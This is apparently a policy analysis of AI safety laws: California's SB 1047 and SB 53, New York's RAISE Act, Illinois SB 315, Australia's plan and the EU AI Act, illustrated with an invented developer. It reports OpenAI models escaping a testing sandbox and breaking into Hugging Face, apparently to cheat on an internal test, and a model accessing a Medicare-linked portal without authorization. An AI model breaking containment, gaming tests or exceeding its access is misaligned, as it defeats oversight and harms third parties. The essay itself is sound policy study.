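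SB 1047 would have let companies release a model without a license. A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance, but the company could submit it up to 30 days after the release. If Tarn ignored worrying test results because a rival was about to launch, the attorney general might not find out until customers were already using the model, unless an employee spoke up.

### How the August amendments changed enforcement

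Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes that Wiener accepted after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases |
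| Civil penalties on developers | Possible before any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Court orders | Named full shutdown and deletion as remedies | Allowed injunctions without naming either remedy |
| False statements about safety | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
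| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |

For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, it could reach 30%. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing would have risked $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, plus any damages the attorney general won in court.

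Anthropic had asked for the amendment limiting enforcement before harm occurs. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) called it the most significant amendment and a serious loss of protection, because the attorney general could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text is somewhat stronger than Brookings described, since it applies this condition to civil penalties and lists injunctions separately. As Calvin noted, a court would still want evidence that irreparable injury was likely before granting an injunction.

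The attorney general might therefore have stopped the release of a model that had plainly failed its biology tests. A developer that tested carelessly but was lucky enough to avoid an accident would probably have paid nothing. Fines for careless testing would have given companies a reason to improve before an accident, when a safety law is most useful.

### What a developer had to be able to shut down

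The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies. The developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but the bill set no specific time limit. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power company that relied on the model.

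Tarn would have had to be able to shut down its model both on its own servers and in a rented data center. If Tarn had published the weights, the duty would not have covered a copy that a university downloaded, because Tarn would not have controlled that copy.

The bill would also have required companies that ran large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off the resources that customer was using to train or run models. This would have provided a second way to stop a model if its developer could not or would not act.

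Both duties concerned the ability to shut a model down. The bill gave no official the authority to order a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to order one, which could take too long if a model was already attacking other computers.

### The dispute over open models

The startup incubator Y Combinator called the "kill switch" a "de facto ban on open-source AI development," according to GZERO Media. Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that an open model's developer essentially could not track other people's changes and make sure an off switch still worked.

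Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist, added in a *Fortune* opinion article that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared somebody might delete it. She expected universities to suffer most, because students and researchers depend on open models and have much less data and computing power than large companies.

Wiener replied that the kill switch requirement was never meant to cover models outside a developer's control. The wording was less clear, because a June 20 amendment added the limit "controlled by a developer" for derivatives but not for "a covered model". Brookings therefore hesitated to call Li's claim a misrepresentation. The final amendments extended the limit to covered models, which settled the objection.

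Open-weight developers had a better objection to the duty of reasonable care. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The protocol had to address the risks of such changes, so an open-weight developer would have had to consider how its model behaved without them. If the model could help a novice make a pathogen once its safeguards were gone, a jury might have decided that publishing it was unreasonable.

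SB 1047 could therefore have prevented some open releases, though only of models with very dangerous abilities. Developers cannot withdraw an open model once they release it, which is a good reason to be stricter about its release. But outside researchers would then lose access to the models they most need to study. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) argued that openness makes it easier for researchers and regulators to test a model's risks.

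The dispute has continued since the veto. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, defended open-weight models.

### Regulating models instead of their uses

Google, Meta, and OpenAI opposed the bill. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that industry critics wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

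The final text met part of this objection by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, rather than making them answer for every crime. The comparison to a word processor also fails for the most dangerous models, because a word processor does not teach its user how to kidnap someone. Rules on use work well for a bank or a hospital, which could lose its license and reputation, but they do little to deter someone who already intends to commit mass murder. The developer may therefore be the last party a law can influence.

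Democrats on the US House science committee raised a more practical concern, writing that the standards and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". Anthropic's later trouble with its own biology thresholds supports their concern. The bill allowed for this gap in standards by requiring reasonable care, which a court could have judged partly by comparing the developer's protocol with those of similar companies. A developer would not have had to perform tests that did not yet exist. But if every company tested poorly, each could have cited the others in its defense, much as chemical companies could cite Responsible Care.

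### The compute threshold

Li and Y Combinator both called the threshold arbitrary. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face expected startups and universities to exceed it before long as computing improved. Newsom worried instead that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous yet fall outside the law.

Wiener defended the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by saying that it excluded every model then available to the public, and that tests had not found those models capable of critical harm. The threshold was also not fixed, because the state agency would have updated it every year from 2027.

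The $100 million minimum, however, could change only with inflation. If a training run needed $120 million of computing power and prices then fell by half, a company could repeat the run for $60 million. The bill would not cover that company, although its model would be just as capable. Wiener had added the minimum to protect startups, but it strengthened Newsom's objection.

After the veto, Newsom asked Bommasani, Singer and other experts to study the matter. They advised against using training compute alone, partly because new methods let companies improve a model by using more computing power while it runs. But they thought it might work as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve closer attention. Training compute can be known early, whereas developers learn the results of danger tests only once a model exists and its effects on society only after release.

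SB 1047 already used compute roughly as a filter. Developers had to test a model only if it was large enough, and whether they could then release it depended on the assessment of risk. The bill therefore did not require testing of small models, however dangerous they were. A better bill might have let the agency require testing of particular small models when evidence of danger appeared.

### Liability for what others do

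Li wrote that if someone misused a model, SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit. But under the final text, to hold a developer liable, the attorney general would have had to show that it had violated one of its duties, and the bill covered only harms that the developer's own work had caused or materially enabled.

Suppose a criminal downloads Tarn's open model, removes its safeguards for a few dollars and uses it to plan an attack with a pathogen. Tarn might be liable if it had never considered that somebody would remove the safeguards. It would have a good defense if it had carefully tested a version without safeguards and found that the model added little to what the criminal could learn elsewhere. Somebody who spent enough on fine-tuning to pass both of the bill's thresholds would become the developer of a new model, with the same duties as Tarn.

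The bill's drafting was still untidy. Read literally, its definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap changes that worried people most. The duty to consider later modifications would probably have covered those changes, but a developer's lawyers could have disputed that for years.

Wiener also pointed out that injured people could already sue a developer of any size under ordinary negligence law. This makes the bill less of a departure than its opponents suggested, since only the attorney general could sue under it for a failure of care. For the same reason, the bill's liability rules would probably have added less than its audits and release ban, which had no equivalent in negligence law.

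### Whether a state should act

OpenAI argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter that the federal government should handle. A single federal rule would have advantages, since federal agencies have classified information about weapons that California lacks. The bill would have yielded to any federal law that preempted it, and its safety duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Kohler reports that Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal replacement. But Congress had not passed one, so leaving the matter to the federal government meant having no such rule for the time being.

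Some members of Congress from California feared that companies would leave the state. Wiener answered that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. His answer did not address another possibility, raised in one of the committee Democrats' letters, that companies might not release models in the state. Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe, but California is a much harder market for an AI company to give up because so many of its customers and employees are there.

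### The veto and the working group

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He rejected the argument that the state had no role in addressing national security risks.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill regulated models based on their size. He wrote that it might give the public a false sense of security about small models while applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of large ones. He wanted rules to take into account whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and to be based on evidence about where AI was heading.

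In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too much and for doing too little. The two criticisms are compatible if one thinks the law should apply wherever there is risk. But Newsom's examples of risk fit AI used by a hospital or a lender better than AI used to make a weapon. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen may be at home, using an ordinary account and no sensitive data. The veto also left small models as unregulated as large ones.

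Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on AI guardrails. The choice of Li was open to criticism because, as Fortune (2024) noted, she had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million.

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 comments on a draft. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state draws on the companies' expertise but ensures that outsiders can check their claims. It cited tobacco companies that suppressed research on their products and energy companies that did not fully share what they knew about climate change, but added that AI companies might have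 different motives.

The report also addressed Newsom's demand for evidence. It counted modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, so a government need not wait for a disaster before acting. It found that signs of danger had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation.

Many of the group's recommendations resemble parts of SB 1047. It favored publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, evaluating models independently and requiring developers to report harmful incidents. It also proposed legal protection for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service can let them ban people who look for flaws. This support for outside checks is some evidence against the suspicion that Li would favor the industry. But the report's eight principles don't include a ban on releasing dangerous models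 or a requirement that developers be able to shut them down.

### What remained after the veto

After the veto, risk assessment before release stayed voluntary, under the White House and Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies. Newsom pointed to forthcoming guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, but neither required companies to test their models. Outside evaluators still needed a developer's invitation and had no duty to report their findings to officials. Developers and cloud companies could choose whether to build shutdown systems.

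Wiener's office said the companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which overlooks the negligence law Wiener had cited in July. California passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, a year later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as a set of transparency measures meant to generate evidence. Newsom did not return to shutdown rules until 2026.

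## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let the developers decide how strict it is. Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and enforce.

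### What the three laws require

GovBuddy's full text of *SB 53* defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York and Illinois use the same definitions.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report of basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

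Large developers have additional duties. Their frameworks must cover ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased model weights and deal with models that get around oversight inside the company. Each release report must summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

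| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; risk summaries with each release | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
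| Reportable incidents | Certain thefts, harms, losses of control and deception by a model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
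| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| New power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | None |

The revenue test leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very powerful model, sell almost nothing and never have to write a framework. The main penalties in all three laws also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law without risking those penalties. California's legislature wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in its findings that their models might later pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to legislate again.

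New York has one provision that resembles a license. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a share of the new office's costs. But the act does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid share. The payments may be more useful than the filings, since they give New York a way to pay for staff who understand the subject. Illinois has a similar registration and fee.

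### How a company's own rule becomes binding

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. It requires them to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, now has $600 million in revenue. Under its framework, a model counts as dangerous if more than half of the novices who use it can complete a set of laboratory tasks needed to make a pathogen. In Tarn's test, 40% of novices complete the tasks with the model, compared with 5% without it. The result is alarming but below Tarn's threshold, so Tarn publishes the figures and releases the model with no extra safeguards. Tarn has complied with SB 53 because it covered the ten topics, followed its framework and told the truth.

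If Tarn had set the threshold at 30% and released the model anyway, the attorney general could have sued it for up to $1 million. Tarn would also risk a penalty if it knowingly reported its 40% result as 20%. SB 53 therefore penalizes a developer for breaking its own rules or lying about its results, but not for setting weak rules.

Tarn could also change its promise, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the test result arrived on Monday, Tarn could raise its threshold from 30% to 50% on Tuesday, release the model on Wednesday and publish its reasons a few weeks later. The attorney general might call this a sham, but the law sets no standard for an adequate justification.

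Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been part of the company's legally required framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and an explanation.

xAI's framework of August 2025 set a lenient threshold. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. A similar release today could lead to a lawsuit under that law, but xAI could protect itself by first writing an exception for coding models into its framework.

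Publishing a weak rule still carries some risk for Tarn. The company's other legal duties still apply under SB 53, so if its model contributed to an outbreak, the victims could cite the 40% result as evidence of negligence. Until somebody is hurt, though, only customers, journalists, employees and lawmakers can press Tarn to do better.

The law may also encourage vagueness, because a developer that promises a particular test by a particular date can break its word much more easily than one that promises "appropriate" testing. New York tries to prevent this by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", and its new office can write regulations to carry out the act. California has no equivalent office with general rulemaking power.

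### Incidents that nobody has to report

The three laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, unauthorized access to them and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behavior.

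If thieves copied the weights of Tarn's best model, Tarn would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. Under SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule, officials might have learned of the theft in time to respond.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to reject the earlier bill.

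The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because they do not apply to incidents outside the definition. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. That is a point in favor of voluntary reporting, although OpenAI could choose what to reveal and when.

New York could respond to a gap like this faster than California because its office may consider additional reporting requirements without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services can recognize an equivalent federal reporting rule, but it cannot broaden the definition under SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

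### What the sponsors traded away

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. The bill also omitted SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

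Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not the contractors and unpaid advisers whom SB 1047 would have protected.

An engineer on Tarn's advertising team who discovers that a colleague falsified the biology results is not covered, but could still report the violation under California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, so the engineer would have much weaker protection for reporting the danger if the results were accurate and Tarn's lax threshold were lawful.

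Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and a monthly update on any investigation. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

New York gave up more. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a replacement. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repealed the original provisions and substituted a version close to SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New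 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes.

The release ban was the most important part of the original RAISE Act that New York dropped. It would have let the attorney general argue that a model with Tarn's 40% result was too dangerous to release, even if Tarn's framework allowed it. Some parts survived, including the 72-hour deadline. *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that developers would originally have reported incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, neither of which worked mainly on AI. The replacement weakened developers' duties but created a better-equipped office to carry out the act.

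These compromises may have been necessary to get any law enacted, since Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough," a remark quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### The audit duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

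The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, sets out who may audit developers. The auditor must show that it is competent, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

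The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules. At Tarn, an auditor would compare the published 40% with the laboratory records, confirm that the tests were done before the release and check which threshold was in force that day. If everything matched, the auditor would report that Tarn had complied. The act would not require the auditor to object that a 50% threshold was reckless.

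Besides comparing documents, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their jobs. This could reveal that a company's sales managers routinely overrule its safety team.

Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier safety. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly objected that audits under a federal framework proposed by OpenAI would rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that nobody has developed. The objection matters less in Illinois, where the audit mainly checks whether a company kept its own commitments. Audits there also do not start until 2028, which leaves more than a year to agree on methods.

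The Illinois law's greatest improvement over voluntary reviews is that it entitles the auditor to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive records on the developer's premises and take no copies. Anthropic was free to cancel part of METR's review, but a developer that cancelled part of an audit required in Illinois could face a penalty for failing to have it done.

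Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either can ask for access to the report, but the Senate's text still lets the developer remove trade secrets and security details from what they see. The same text exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected them to have one sometimes. SB 1047 was clearer, since it would have given California's attorney general the full report.

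The audit also comes late. If Tarn released a model in February 2028, an auditor might not report on it until the following year. A critical report would not take the model off the market, although the attorney general could seek penalties for the violations it described.

Illinois tried to keep weaker federal rules from replacing its audit requirement. In California and New York, a developer can follow a recognized federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. Illinois lets a federal rule replace more of its requirements, but only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits. California has since passed audit laws of its own, but they do not require any developer to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

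### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published on November 10, 2026, examines how California should implement SB 53. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence while lawmakers are still unsure what to require. The law follows the "trust but verify" approach that Newsom's working group recommended. The study calls the law a critical first step, but says California must build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

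Many of the study's contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. By the time it was published, one had joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the working group, was at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group was at OpenAI.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first official summary is not due until January 1, 2027. In the summary, the Office of Emergency Services will combine the incidents and remove identifying details, so readers may not learn which companies reported them. The published frameworks are easier to check, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating its own framework.

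The first accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only when such capabilities occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which the company believed the model lacked (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report.

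In effect, OpenAI interpreted its own rule on the day it applied it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not specify whether they should treat a safety framework the same way. If courts accept a company's reading whenever its framework is unclear, the company will be able to use its careless drafting as a defense.

The second accusation is harder to answer. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in every category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

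OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. Those assessments may well satisfy the law's purpose for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks and to publish summaries of the assessments they make under them. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it still has to explain why it did not publish the results. If it did not assign them, it seems to have departed from its framework.

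The dispute shows that a transparency mandate has some value. A small nonprofit could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's written rules, and OpenAI now faces a penalty for breaking them. Before 2026, those rules were promises that OpenAI was free to break.

However, the penalty is small. If a court counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. A single maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The fine would hardly deter a developer racing a rival to market, although the developer might worry more about a public finding that it broke a safety law.

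The attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty in either dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The two disputes fit that prediction, since a nonprofit found the alleged violations by reading public documents, a method that could not have uncovered a falsified laboratory result.

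### Heavy costs or existing practice?

Companies complain about having to follow different laws in different states, and Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes a common model taking shape, and the laws' texts mostly support this view. The ten framework topics and the definition of an incident are almost identical in all three laws. A developer could write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. It would still have to deal with three sets of officials, register in two states and pay for the Illinois audit.

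A developer can satisfy SB 53's reporting rule with the system card, the technical and safety document that many companies already publish with a model. METR's review of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, not counting the time of Anthropic's own staff, which gives a rough idea of what an audit might take. Even if an Illinois audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have one.

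OpenAI described larger costs after the Hugging Face attack, saying that stronger security for training and testing had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." But OpenAI introduced those measures in response to its own incidents, and SB 53 did not require them, so they are better evidence of what an expanded law might cost than of what SB 53 costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an expansion could give established companies a "moat" against smaller competitors, but that the protections might be necessary anyway. The revenue threshold prevents most of this problem under the current law, and lawmakers could keep it in a stronger one.

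Two think tanks that usually favor lighter regulation are fairly comfortable with the approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53 with leaving room for experiment because it requires disclosure instead of imposing technical requirements and approvals before release. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Their support makes it unlikely that the current laws are a crushing burden.

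It also supports the opposite complaint, that the laws merely write existing practice into statute. New York's legislature repeated California's finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. A company with a framework in 2025 did not have to make any of its thresholds stricter to comply.

The mandate matters more for companies that were late or inconsistent. Model Republic reports that xAI published its full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul, following a draft that was mostly placeholders. It also reports that users appeared to have access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while the company cited an evaluation of the previous one. SB 53 requires a company to publish its report on a new model no later than the model's release, so that timing is no longer voluntary.

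Some of the laws' duties had no real equivalent in the earlier pledges. Companies must now tell the state about the risks they find from using their own models internally, and they can face a penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Regulation may also have broadened what OpenAI promises. Its May framework, which it says explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements, includes the loss-of-control category that the Midas Project says is missing from OpenAI's older policy. OpenAI has yet to publish a loss-of-control tier for any of the three releases in the September complaint.

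## Australia's voluntary plan and the European Union's binding act

California, New York and Illinois require developers to follow safety rules that the developers mostly write themselves. Australia and the European Union made more sweeping choices. Australia proposed binding rules in 2024, dropped that proposal in December 2025 in favor of existing law and voluntary guidance, and announced in November 2026 that it would regulate frontier developers after all. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code describes one way to meet those duties.

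### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024, the Australian government published a paper proposing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. In its summary *National AI Plan*, the law firm Lander & Rogers describes the proposals as broadly aligned with the EU's approach. But the government's National AI Plan, which Industry Minister Tim Ayres released on December 2, 2025, left them out. Johnson (2025) writes in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted by pausing work on the ten guardrails.

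The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), relies on laws that apply to any technology, such as those on consumer protection, privacy and online safety. Each regulator handles AI in its own field, as the medicines regulator already does for software in medical devices. Businesses get voluntary guidance, including six recommended practices for adopting AI and advice on labeling AI-generated content. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, watch for new risks and advise ministers and regulators. CommBank's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025) puts the institute's funding at A$29.9 million.

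The government argued that Australia's existing laws were strong, that regulators knew their own industries, and that it could respond to new harms with targeted changes. A Treasury review had found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protection as buyers of anything else. The government also considered investment and the cost of regulation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the government had already encouraged private investments that could grow to more than A$100 billion. According to New Kerala's *Australian govt releases national AI plan*, the plan avoided strict new laws after a report warned that regulation could cost the economy billions.

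As in the US states with similar plans, existing law could deal with many ordinary harms but required little of frontier developers before harm occurred. No Australian regulator was responsible for overseeing the development of frontier models. The institute could study a model, but the safety chapter describes no power to demand access to it or stop its release.

Critics noticed other gaps. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports warnings from legal and academic experts that existing law left organizations exposed when they automated high-stakes decisions, although supporters praised the plan's focus on innovation. *Australia’s national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI* (2025), republished by QOSHE, criticized the plan for lacking specifics and measurable targets. *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, March 2026) noted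 that the government had scrapped its own proposal for an expert advisory body and that the institute was still recruiting staff.

### The Medicare breach and the reversal

The government promised in the plan to regulate further if necessary, and it soon had a reason to. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health system. The government ordered a review in September, after OpenAI reported the breach.

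On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing information about their safety frameworks.

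The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Some are only recommendations to consider a measure, such as criminal penalties for the worst violations, so accepting them does not mean the measure will become law.

None of this is legally binding yet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027, while EconoTimes (2026), in *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, reported that the government had not set a date for introducing it.

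A defender of the 2025 plan could say it worked as intended, because the government waited for evidence and then proposed rules for a few frontier companies instead of burdening every business that used AI in a high-risk setting. This argument has some merit, but the evidence came from a breach of a government health portal. Nobody knows whether the 2024 guardrails would have prevented it. The EU's duties were already law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they did not prevent that attack.

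The government has also changed its argument about investment. In 2025 it expected a light approach to help attract investors, but according to EconoTimes, it now says the mandatory framework will build trust and attract investment. That makes it harder to assume that binding rules reduce investment.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to all general-purpose models and deals mainly with documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", in practice a small number of the most advanced ones. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives two examples of systemic risk: making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and loss of control over the model.

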